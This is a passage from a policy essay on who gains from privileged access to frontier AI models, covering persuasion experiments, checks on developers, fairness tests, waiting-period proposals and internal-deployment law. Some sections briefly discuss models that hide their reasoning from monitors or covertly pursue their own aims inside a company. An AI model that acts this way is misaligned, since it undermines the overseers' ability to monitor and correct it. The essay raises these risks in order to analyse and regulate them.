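| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them returned and studied the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI's advantage, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

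The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

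In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A campaign would therefore need to reach people close to the vote or talk to them repeatedly. It would also need them to stay for the conversation, which the study's participants were paid to do. Even so, an effect of a few points just before the vote could decide a close election.

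The study provides only limited evidence that privileged access matters, because all its AI persuaders were models that the public could use, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If their advantage comes from producing many claims quickly, an unreleased model might add little, and an opposing campaign could do the same with a public model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap, widely available persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

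They also describe a kind of power that equal access would not remove. If both sides of a campaign rely on the same few models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models will generate arguments for. There has been at least one crude attempt to influence a model's answers. Stix and colleagues cite reports, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, that xAI's Grok 3 at one point had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An instruction like that can affect every user's answers at once. A subtler bias trained into the model would be harder to find.

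### Rivals, suppliers and states

One objection to premise 4 is that no developer is alone at the frontier. If Anthropic tried to use its models to dominate a market or attack its opponents, OpenAI and Google could use similar models to compete or defend against the attack. The leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this is a real check today. The check would weaken if one company pulled well ahead, or if a few months were long enough to gain a permanent advantage. Rivals also protect other people only when their interests align. Three companies with equally strong models can keep one another from dominating and still have far more influence than everyone else combined.

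Developers also depend on others for chips, electricity and money. A chip supplier or a large investor could threaten to withdraw, and a court could order a company to stop. These checks are strong when a company's plans are visible and take years, but much weaker when the plans are secret, because a supplier has no reason to cut off a customer that seems to be doing ordinary research. Suppliers and investors may also want a share of the gains. If they do use their leverage, they may only add a few chip makers and investment funds to the group that makes the decisions.

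States have the strongest means of intervening. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models with a single letter, and no AI company has an army to resist such an order. For now this makes a company takeover of a major state very unlikely. But officials have to know about a danger before they can act on it, and the US review of new models may not cover a model its developer never plans to release. A government might also hesitate to act against a company whose AI runs the government's own defences.

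The state can also be the threat. One risk factor in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that leaders who already command an army could replace its people with AI. A state strong enough to control every AI company could use their models against its own citizens, and it would need the cooperation of fewer officials and soldiers than past governments did.

### Thousands of employees or a few executives

Employees can limit what a company does with its models by refusing to work on a project or telling outsiders about it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. More recently, people at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills about unreleased models that their employers had not announced.

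Staff don't always use their influence to restrain their leaders, though. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Confidentiality agreements and shareholdings also give staff reasons to stay quiet.

Who gains power from the best model depends largely on how many people can use it. Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for a whole company, for selected teams and for a few leaders. If thousands of employees have the model, the company may gain power, but no small group inside it has much of an advantage over colleagues. The employees also know what the model can do, which makes secret misuse harder to arrange.

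If each person who knows about a serious abuse has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 5% for five people and more than 99% for 500. In practice, a small group is safer for a plotting leader than this formula suggests, because colleagues influence one another's choices and the leader would pick the group's members for their loyalty.

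Limiting access to a few executives therefore concentrates the advantage and removes a check. Stix and colleagues add that some employees may be able to write the instructions that define how an internal model behaves. In principle, one of them could instruct it to always act in that employee's interest. Someone would be more likely to notice if hundreds of colleagues used and monitored the same system.

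Automation could weaken employees' check on a company's leaders even if everyone at the company has access. A threat to resign matters when the company can't continue without its researchers. If AI does most of their work, the leaders can dismiss them, and former researchers can no longer see what the company is doing.

Companies also have good reasons to restrict their strongest models. Every extra user might steal the model, misuse it or give a foreign government access. A firm that limits a dangerous model to 20 people makes theft less likely, but it also makes it easier for those 20 to misuse the model. It can reduce this second risk by letting people outside the group see how the model is used, which is partly why Stix and colleagues call for oversight bodies inside AI companies.

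## What it would mean to empower humanity rather than an elite

Suppose a law firm gets early access to a new model and wins more of its cases, while its cleaners use a free chatbot to fill in their tax forms. Everyone at the firm can do more than before, but the gap between the lawyers and the cleaners has grown. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about premise 5, that unequal access empowers an elite rather than humanity, because they mean different things by "empower".

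### Four tests

At least four meanings are plausible, and each gives a test.

1. Absolute gain: everyone can do more than before.
2. Relative position: no group falls far behind another compared with where it stood before.
3. Sufficiency: everyone has enough to run their own life, for example to understand a lease, deal with a bank and get sound medical advice.
4. Contestability: people can contest the decisions of those who are ahead, and sometimes reverse them.

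Absolute gain is the easiest test to pass, because it allows one group to gain a thousand times as much as another as long as nobody loses. The relative position test measures changes in the gap between groups, so a very unequal society passes if AI makes it no more unequal. Under the sufficiency test, the lead of the people at the top matters only if it changes how much everyone else needs.

Contestability comes from a tradition in political philosophy concerned with domination, which *Domination and Global Political Justice* defines as "subjection to the will of others". On this view, a servant with a generous master is still not free, because the master could change his mind and the servant could do nothing about it.

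Buchanan, Cole and Keohane explain why the contestability test has to be separate from the others in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2009). They argue that denying women in the United States the right to vote until 1920 was unjust apart from any poverty it caused. A new communications technology that gave some people an undemocratic advantage in national politics would likewise be unjust, even if nobody went hungry. But they accept that some political inequality is unavoidable and some is fair, such as the influence of an exceptionally good leader. Being ahead is therefore not enough to fail the contestability test.

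### Three imagined societies

In three hypothetical societies, everyone starts with a capability of 1, which AI then multiplies. In the steep society, AI multiplies the elite's capability by 10 and everyone else's by 2. In the moderate society, it multiplies the elite's by 3 and everyone else's by 2. In the equal society, it multiplies everyone's by 1.5.

| Test | Steep (10 and 2) | Moderate (3 and 2) | Equal (1.5 for all) |
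|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative position | Fail: the rest have a fifth of the elite's capability | Borderline: the rest have two-thirds | Pass: no gap |
| Sufficiency, if a person needs 1.8 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Contestability | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

All three societies pass the test of absolute gain, so anyone who uses only that test has no objection to the steep one. The equal society does best on relative position, but ordinary people there can do a quarter less than in the other two. Anyone who prefers the equal society has to explain why ordinary people should accept that loss.

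The sufficiency results depend on my choice of 1.8. All three societies would pass if people needed only 1.2, and all three would fail if they needed 2.5. What people need can also rise with what others have. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, recalls Adam Smith's observation that a day labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without one. Today people plausibly need a smartphone or other internet access, a credit card and an address. If landlords, banks and courts come to assume that everyone has a capable AI assistant, someone without one will be worse off than before such assistants existed.

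Suppose people need a quarter of whatever the elite has. In the steep society they need 2.5 and have only 2, so that society now fails. The moderate and equal societies both pass easily. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane describe an extreme case, in which biomedically enhanced people cooperate in such complex ways that the unenhanced can barely take part. They compare the unenhanced to people with disabilities who can't get into a public building.

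The multipliers don't determine whether people can contest decisions. The elite in the steep society could consist of thousands of rival researchers, answerable to independent courts and an elected government. The equal society could be a dictatorship in which AI has made everyone, including the secret police, 1.5 times as capable. Applying the test requires knowing whether people find out about decisions that affect them, whether they get reasons, and whether someone independent can overturn the decisions.

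The size of the gap still matters, since a regulator that is far less capable than a company may not notice what the company is hiding. But even when the gap is small, people may be unable to contest decisions. The customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 got it only about two weeks late, but they had nowhere to appeal.

### Positional goods and levelling down

Ordinary people have the same capability in the steep society as in the moderate one. Moving from the steep society to the moderate one takes 7 units from each member of the elite and seems to give nothing to anyone else. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

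Some goods are positional. Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods whose scarcity technology can't relieve, such as a Rembrandt painting or an elite private education. He contrasted them with material goods, such as flushing toilets and high-quality food. Hirsch never gave an exact definition, but Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) reconstructs one from the book: positional goods are scarce, and their supply can't be increased much, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

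Most philosophers use a different definition, from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's paper *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), in which a good is positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution. A well-paid job is positional in Hirsch's sense because the number of such jobs is limited, while a degree is positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense because it helps less in getting that job when other applicants have better degrees. AI capability is often positional in this second sense because people use it to compete for something scarce.

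In *More on Positional Goods* (2004), Brighouse summarizes the paper as arguing that levelling down a positional good may improve some people's absolute position with respect to other goods, and perhaps overall. The argument doesn't rely on envy or on valuing equality for its own sake. Freiman examines it in *Priority and Position* and considers it the strongest available account of egalitarianism.

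A lawsuit between a member of the elite and an ordinary person shows how this could work. In a simple model that economists use for contests, each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. Before AI, each side has a 50% chance. In the steep society the ordinary person's chance falls to 2/12, or about 17%, although she is twice as capable as before. In the moderate society it is 2/5, or 40%, and in the equal society it is still 50%. She wins fewer cases than before in both unequal societies, so neither passes even the test of absolute gain for litigation. Reducing the elite's capability would raise her chance of winning, even if her own stayed the same.

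Tyssedal thinks the general claim about levelling down is false. He imagines ten candidates for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Narrowing the gaps in education without changing the order would leave the same three people with the jobs. If all ten had the same education, there would still be only three jobs, and employers would have to fill them some other way, which might not favour the people who lost out before.

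By this reasoning, the moderate society is no better than the steep one, because a side with 3 beats a side with 2 as surely as a side with 10 would. That seems right for winner-take-all contests, such as a race to place a stock-market order first, but wrong for lawsuits. Those also depend on the evidence, the judge and luck, so the weaker side has a better chance when the gap is smaller.

Cass points out that there may be ways to help people who are behind without taking anything from those ahead. One is to create more of what people compete for. Unequal education, for instance, might lead to new industries and better jobs for everyone. Another is to weaken the link between position and reward. For example, a court that limits each side to 20 pages of argument reduces the advantage of a litigant whose model can draft a thousand.

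Neither method works for what Cass calls position-defined goods, which consist in having a particular rank or standing. For example, growth can't produce two winners of the same race. Cass argues that a person's status as a citizen is such a good. If so, giving second-class citizens better tools would not make them equals, which is another reason to keep contestability separate from the tests that measure capability.

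### Which uses of AI are positional

One general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, so whether the elite's extra capability harms others depends on how the elite uses it.

| Use of AI | How positional it is | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical help | Mostly not | A correct diagnosis helps a patient whatever care others get |
| Repairing shared software | Mostly not | One repair can protect every user who installs it |
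| Research | Partly | Everyone can use a published result, but only one group can be first or own the patent |
| Learning | Partly | Understanding is useful in itself, but a qualification loses value when others have better ones |
| Litigation | Largely | When one side wins, the other usually loses |
| Short-term trading | Largely | The first trader to spot a wrong price makes most of the profit, often at the expense of slower traders |
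| Elections | Almost entirely | Better campaigning doesn't create more seats |

Brighouse and Swift's examples of positional goods include education, legal representation and political influence. They even call health a "latent" positional good, because healthy people have an advantage in competing for jobs. But that advantage is a small part of why people want to be healthy. Someone whose doctor catches a cancer early is hardly worse off because other patients' doctors do the same.

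The more positional uses can have wider benefits too. A lawyer with a better model may advise a client to drop a hopeless case, which saves both sides money. A voter who uses AI to understand the parties' tax plans benefits whichever party wins.

In the steep society, reducing the elite's capability from 10 to 3 would delay treatments that everyone wants if the elite spent its time on medical research, but would help the rest if it spent its time on lawsuits and election campaigns. A developer can try to get the benefits without the harm by limiting what customers may do with a model, as Anthropic does when it approves organisations only for security work. It is much harder to limit its own staff, who use the model to build the next one.

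### Unequal human enhancement

Before today's AI models existed, philosophers had a similar dispute about drugs and genetic techniques that might improve people's memory or intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, consider the worry that these would add to the advantages of elites. They agree that enhancements would be a waste if they only improved a person's position relative to others, because each person's gain would be an equal loss to other people. But they argue that a good memory is valuable even if everyone has one, and that when an enhanced person solves a problem for society, other people benefit too.

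They think the effect on inequality would depend partly on whether enhancements were expensive, like good schools, or cheap, like caffeine. A drug that worked best for people with poor memories would narrow the gap in ability, even if the gap between rich and poor remained.

Competition could still make a voluntary enhancement hard to refuse. If patients preferred hospitals where the staff took drugs to stay alert, doctors who declined might struggle to find work. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to literacy. Living in a modern society is very hard without being able to read, but few people regard that pressure as a problem. The comparison works best where nearly everyone has the chance to learn to read.

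The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues against the inequality worry in his book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). According to Anomaly's (2012) review, he replies that enhancement drugs would help people with the weakest abilities most, and would become cheap once their patents expired. In effect, early users pay for what later reaches everyone. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane give examples of technologies that reduce inequality once they are cheap. Calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic, and mobile phones help poor people organise economic and political activity.

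Anomaly doesn't find this fully convincing. If biotechnology improves fast enough, the rich could gain large advantages before each drug reaches the poor, so the gap could widen even though everyone eventually gets every drug. A gap widens in the same way when a follower stays a fixed time behind a leader who is speeding up. Sparrow's *Enhancement and obsolescence* (2015) adds the prospect of an "enhanced rat race", in which each enhanced generation loses out to the next. Sparrow accepts that the argument doesn't apply to every enhancement. It depends partly on how fast the technology improves and whether people can update the enhancements they already have.

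The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* argues that even cheap enhancements that everyone could use might increase inequality, because they could let one highly skilled person do work that would otherwise take several people. Likewise, if everyone in the equal society becomes 1.5 times as capable, an employer may need only two-thirds as many staff for the same work, and those who lose their jobs won't feel empowered.

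As Anomaly reads him, Buchanan doesn't think inequality is wrong in itself, but he objects when some people improve their lives in ways that undermine others' ability to do the same. He proposes a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation rather than relying on prices to fall by themselves. The institute would reward companies for developing enhancements for people too poor to form a market. It would also press companies to temporarily suspend some of their monopoly rights if an innovation was adding to extreme inequality. Anomaly calls the plan "quixotic", especially because most of the burden would fall on a few firms in powerful countries.

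### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The reply that early users pay for everyone else partly fits AI. Prices for a given level of capability have fallen quickly, and the public got most of Mythos's abilities about nine weeks after Glasswing's first members did. AI also avoids part of Sparrow's rat race, because a subscriber can switch to a better model the day it comes out, whereas an adult can't replace the genes her parents chose.

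The reply is weaker for the most privileged users. A developer's own staff don't pay to use its models, and Anthropic offered Glasswing's partners usage credits. Much of the money for new models comes from investors and ordinary customers, so people who get access later are, in a sense, helping to pay for the access of those who get it first.

A developer's exclusive control of an AI model also has no expiry date, unlike a patent. A drug company has to publish its invention to get a patent, and after about 20 years anyone may make the drug. An AI developer can keep a model's parameters secret for as long as it likes. So far, competition and copying have spread AI capabilities, but no law requires a developer to share them.

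The most important difference between AI and biomedical enhancement is that a company can withdraw an AI service. *Beyond Humanity?*, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines a biomedical enhancement as an intervention that works "by acting directly on the body or brain". A company can't remotely switch off a change to someone's genes. Drugs are less secure because their supply can stop, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that users could then suffer withdrawal symptoms or impairments. They also ask whether dependence makes a life less dignified, and answer that if it does, agriculture may have been a great mistake. But farming involves millions of suppliers, while one government letter was enough to cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

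A fair test of sufficiency therefore has to measure what people would still have if their provider cut them off. Suppose ordinary people in the steep society have a capability of 2 only because they rent a model from the elite, and would fall back to 1.3 without it. If they need 1.8, they have enough while they can rent the model, but they have to stay on good terms with the elite to keep it. Their situation would also fail on contestability if they could lose access by complaining.

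Open-weight models are the closest thing AI has to a drug with an expired patent. Someone who can run a good one on her own computer can keep using it whatever its developer decides. If an open-weight model gave her 1.9, she would still have enough after losing the rented one. For this purpose, whether open-weight models are good enough for what she has to do matters more than whether they match the frontier.

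### How many people have each kind of access

Real societies have more than two groups, and the available figures count different things.

| Group | Size |
|---|---|
| People who use ChatGPT each week, September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| US firms that use AI, July 2026 | 22% |
| Organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, June 2026 | About 200 |
| Partners in Google's Fairwind Program, September 2026 | More than 650 |

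About one in seven people in the world use ChatGPT each week. That count includes people who use the free version or ask only one question a week, so it is a poor measure of how much each person gains. Many others use rival products, but billions of people probably use none of these products. They benefit from AI only when others use it, for example to develop a medicine or repair the software on their phones. Absolute gain for everyone is therefore still a hope, even though general access has grown very large.

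The 22% figure for US firms comes from a Census Bureau survey question that counts a two-person shop and a large bank equally, so the share of workers whose employers use AI may be well above 22%. Still, more than three-quarters of firms were not using AI even though anyone could buy a strong model for $20 a month. Privileged access doesn't explain why these firms are behind, and most of them would gain more from learning to use a public model than from an invitation to Glasswing.

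The few hundred organisations with access to restricted models are a tiny group by comparison. Their security work also protects people without access, but the small numbers look worse when judged by contestability, meaning whether people can challenge a developer's decisions. ChatGPT's users can move to a rival if OpenAI treats them badly, which gives them some influence as long as the rivals are nearly as good. But they have no say in which organisations get the next model first.

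## Rules proposed to narrow or police the gap

Most of the rules now under discussion are meant to make AI development safer, not to share its benefits more equally. Some would slow down the people who have the best models, and others would let outsiders watch them. Only a few would give anyone else a better model, and some could widen the gap.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. The forecaster Lifland (2026) quotes these details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

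The wait would restrict insiders without giving outsiders anything. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos 105 days before the public got Fable 5. Waiting 14 days before using it to develop new models would have cut their head start in that research to 91 days, a 60-day wait to 45, and a 90-day wait to 15. In other work they would have kept the full 105 days. Anthropic's own 14-day rule also covers only model development, so it would not stop an employee from using a new model to plan a sales campaign.

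Gould and Bostock used a model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, to estimate how much a wait would slow AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because slower research on one generation also delays the next. Even 126 days is only about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

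A simplified equation shows why the effect is limited. Suppose the speed of research depends only on the capability of the models that researchers may use, and a model must reach age δ before they may use it:

dA/dt = k·A(t − δ)

Capability (A) then settles into growth at rate g, where g = k·e^(−gδ). The table assumes that capability would double every four months if there were no wait.

| Wait | Doubling time | Time to improve eightfold |
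|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 12.9 months |
| 60 days | 5.2 months | 15.6 months |
| 90 days | 5.7 months | 17.2 months |
| 9 months | 8.4 months | 25.2 months |

Researchers always have an older model to work with, so even a nine-month wait only roughly doubles the time they need. The equation leaves out what people contribute and any change in the strength of the feedback, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

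Slower growth also narrows the gap in capability a little. If every developer waits 60 days and followers stay four months behind, the leader's advantage falls from 2 times to about 1.7 times.

Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. His estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they don't independently support Gould and Bostock's. He also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If a developer could call a series of small updates the same model, it might rarely have to wait.

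Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is longer than a 14-day wait, but Lifland's modelling suggests that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A delay can also be useful because of the work done during it. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says the delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

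Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### How an outsider could check the wait

Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay does not provide for anyone to check compliance with the 14-day rule or record which jobs used the new model. A developer could break such a rule without outsiders finding out, and a developer that followed it could not prove it.

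A LessWrong post from earlier in November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), proposes a wait that would be easier to check. Developers would file a hash of each model version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's parameters. It changes if the parameters change, so the auditor could identify a version without having a copy. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the filing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

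The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to stop another model already causing harm.

Developers could continue training a version while it waited. annawang considered banning that too, but thought a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the delay and could produce a sudden jump afterwards.

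A filed hash shows that a particular version existed by a particular date. It can't show that nobody used that version before the wait ended, or that the developer has no unfiled versions. To check this, the auditor would need records of what ran on the company's machines and some assurance that the records were complete. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments speed up work on verification technology, mainly so that parties who don't trust each other can make agreements.

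### Limits on computing power

Lifland is more hopeful about capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Unlike a waiting period, a cap could directly help customers, because it would free chips for other work. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power for research and 40% to serve customers. If the law capped research at 30%, the developer could use 70% to serve customers, an increase of three-quarters. That would narrow the gap in volume, though the developer might instead lease the chips to someone else or buy fewer of them.

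Fist and colleagues propose something similar for when automated AI research poses severe risks. Governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. The group, which includes researchers at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, is not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

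The usual objection to slowing US AI development is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers so closely. They learn from American models' answers, published research and leaked ideas, so they would have less to copy if US developers slowed down.

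ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes three times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power loses only about 0.63 of a step, since 3^0.63 is about 2.

### Patel's amendment

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but wants the public to have the model during it. Under his amendment, no developer could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that this would help developers find problems with the model, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and prevent an extreme concentration of power in the leading company.

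For research on new models, the rule would reverse the usual order of access. If it had applied to Mythos and Anthropic had still released Fable 5 when it did, Anthropic could have started using Mythos to build better models on 7 September 2026 instead of in late February. By then, any customer would have had access to Fable for 90 days. This addresses Patel's worry that the gap between internal and public models will widen, because a developer could not use a model it kept private to pull further ahead.

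Under Patel's version of public release, developers could add classifiers against cyberattacks and bioweapons, and could even make the public model refuse frontier AI research. Anthropic, for example, could use Mythos internally if Fable, with its added safeguards, had been public for long enough. The amendment would reduce the gaps in timing and general capability but allow a gap in safeguards. A rival AI company still could not use the public model for the research that matters most to the leader.

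The rule could also leave a gap in how much people can use the model. A developer might technically comply while charging an enormous price or allowing only ten requests a day. The law would need a minimum standard, such as requiring developers to sell the model's output to almost anyone at a price related to the cost of running it. Even then, the developer's staff could use far more of it than most customers could afford.

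The amendment also gives developers a reason to release models too early, even though Patel says they should take the time they need. Each extra day of safety testing would delay their research with the new model by a day. Amodei's principles would partly solve this by requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. However, whoever does the tests would have considerable power, since a delay in approving a release would also delay the company's research.

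China is a harder problem for Patel than for Amodei. ChinaTalk expects that if American developers held their models back for longer, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the true gap between them would stay the same or grow. Patel's rule instead rewards early release. Making the public model refuse AI research would stop foreign developers from using it as a research assistant, but they could still train their own models on its answers about other subjects.

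### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research?

Patel's main argument is that the problems a developer must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. If that is right, a company can't say a model is too dangerous for customers and still use it for research.

A model that faithfully does whatever its user asks could help a terrorist design a weapon, and it could also write training code that does exactly what a researcher intended. To release it safely, the developer would need refusals and classifiers that withstand determined attempts to get around them. Those safeguards would do little to make the training code more trustworthy, so releasing a model safely raises some problems that trusting it to write training code does not.

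The risk of misuse also depends on the number of users. If one person in a million wanted to build a weapon, that would be about 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A company with 5,000 staff would probably employ no such person, and it could vet its staff and record what they did.

These arguments don't work for a model that pursues aims of its own. The danger then depends mostly on what the model can access, which may be a great deal inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that internal models often have fewer safeguards and may be able to read private code, run experiments or start training runs. A model that hides its intentions could do more lasting damage there than in a conversation with a customer.

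Patel's argument is strongest when a company withholds a model because its monitors don't work. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that models were hiding their reasoning, which would make monitoring less reliable for both internal and public use. Internal monitors might still do better, since a company can examine its own work more slowly and thoroughly than millions of private conversations, but the company would have to show that they do.

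Whether a model is too dangerous for internal research depends on why it is too dangerous for the public, and a regulator could require the developer to give its reason. If the developer is worried about misuse by strangers, limited internal use might be acceptable, with safeguards against misuse by the company's own leaders, for whom a perfectly obedient model would be an ideal tool. If the developer can't trust the model, it should not use that model to build another one.

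### Access for researchers and embedded evaluators

Outside researchers can look for problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to publish. Most proposals would let them test a model, study its safeguards or see internal results. That access would narrow the gap in information, and sometimes in timing, but it wouldn't give a hospital or a small business anything new to use.

The LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties* also discusses letting outside safety groups use the best models for their own research. That would narrow the capability gap for perhaps a few hundred people. They could check a developer's claims with tools as good as the developer's own, which is useful if AI does much of the work of finding flaws in AI. The main objection is security, since each additional user could leak the model's secrets or misuse it.

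Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that they work as the company describes. He notes that the White House accord recommends similar steps for the industry. According to Tech Trenches, his essay also suggests that an evaluator could judge where safety work ends and capabilities research begins. An evaluator with access to the company's computer records could also check the 14-day wait.

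Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. AI evaluators have so far been in a weaker position. Nuclear inspectors have legal authority, while METR needed Anthropic's consent to work there and had to let the company redact its report.

A law could make access compulsory and let evaluators show unredacted evidence to a regulator. Companies would reasonably worry about leaks to competitors. Kwon and Casper accept that AI developers have legitimate trade secrets but point out that other high-risk industries have found ways to let regulators verify claims without making the details public. Doing the same for AI would take secure facilities and enough people with the right expertise.

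Evaluators can report a problem, but someone else has to act on it. Amodei would let the government block commercial releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects disputed judgements anyway, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. A published process would still improve on June 2026, when customers could not find out why officials had approved some of them and not others.

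### What existing laws require

Most AI law concerns products that companies sell or release, but some also covers what they do with models internally. Kwon and Casper compared the rules in the US and the European Union as they stood in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's equivalent is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

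| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company | The same, but only for models with some connection to New York | Probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use |
| Regular information for regulators | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, every quarter | The same | A general safety framework, with detailed reports when a model goes on the market |
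| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reporting duty applies throughout a model's life |
| Additional protection | Channels for anonymous reports and protection for some whistleblowers | Developers must register every two years | Developers must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially |

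Kwon and Casper identify three gaps. The first is uncertainty about which internal uses the rules cover. Neither state law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that 50 researchers trying a model for a month are still testing it. The EU act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify, but no case has settled the question.

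The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would ban developers from deploying a model without taking part in a government evaluation programme. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover a model used only inside it.

The second gap is that companies can change internal models continuously, while most legal checks happen at fixed times. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so a quarterly report might arrive after staff had moved on to the next model. A company might also make many small changes, none of which counts as material by its own criteria. The EU rules respond to this by tying new assessments to changes in capability, but the developer decides when a change is large enough to require one.

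The third gap is that regulators lack information about internal models. When a company sells a model, customers and researchers find problems on their own, but outsiders see an internal model only if the company shows it to them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model parameters, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register solves only part of this problem because it lists developers but not their internal models.

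These laws mainly narrow the gap in information between developers and regulators, and most of what regulators learn about internal use stays confidential. The laws were not designed to share access. A company that obeyed all of them could still let its staff use a model for a year before the public could.

### Closing the legal gaps

Kwon and Casper set out several options without endorsing one. Duties could begin when a model does important work, reaches sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls the activity. This test matches the danger well but depends on the company's honesty. Duties could instead begin once staff have used a certain amount of computing power to run a model. A regulator can check that number more easily, but this test could cover a harmless model that many people use and miss a dangerous one that few use.

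One possible penalty, barring a company from releasing models until it follows the rules for internal use, could widen the access gap, because its staff would keep the best model while its customers waited for the next one. Fines in proportion to revenue, or personal liability for executives who lie about internal models, would avoid this. Kwon and Casper add that employees may be the only people who know about a violation, which makes whistleblower protection essential.

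Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research address their five recommendations to the companies themselves.

- **Tests before internal use.** A company should check whether a model covertly pursues its own aims before staff start relying on it.
- **Rules on who may use it.** Access should depend on what a person needs for their work and, possibly, on a security clearance.
- **Two oversight bodies.** A board and a separate team should supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules.
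- **Limited disclosure.** Relevant government agencies and cleared staff should get a system card before internal use begins.
- **Emergency plans.** Companies and governments should prepare together for dangers that get past the other measures.

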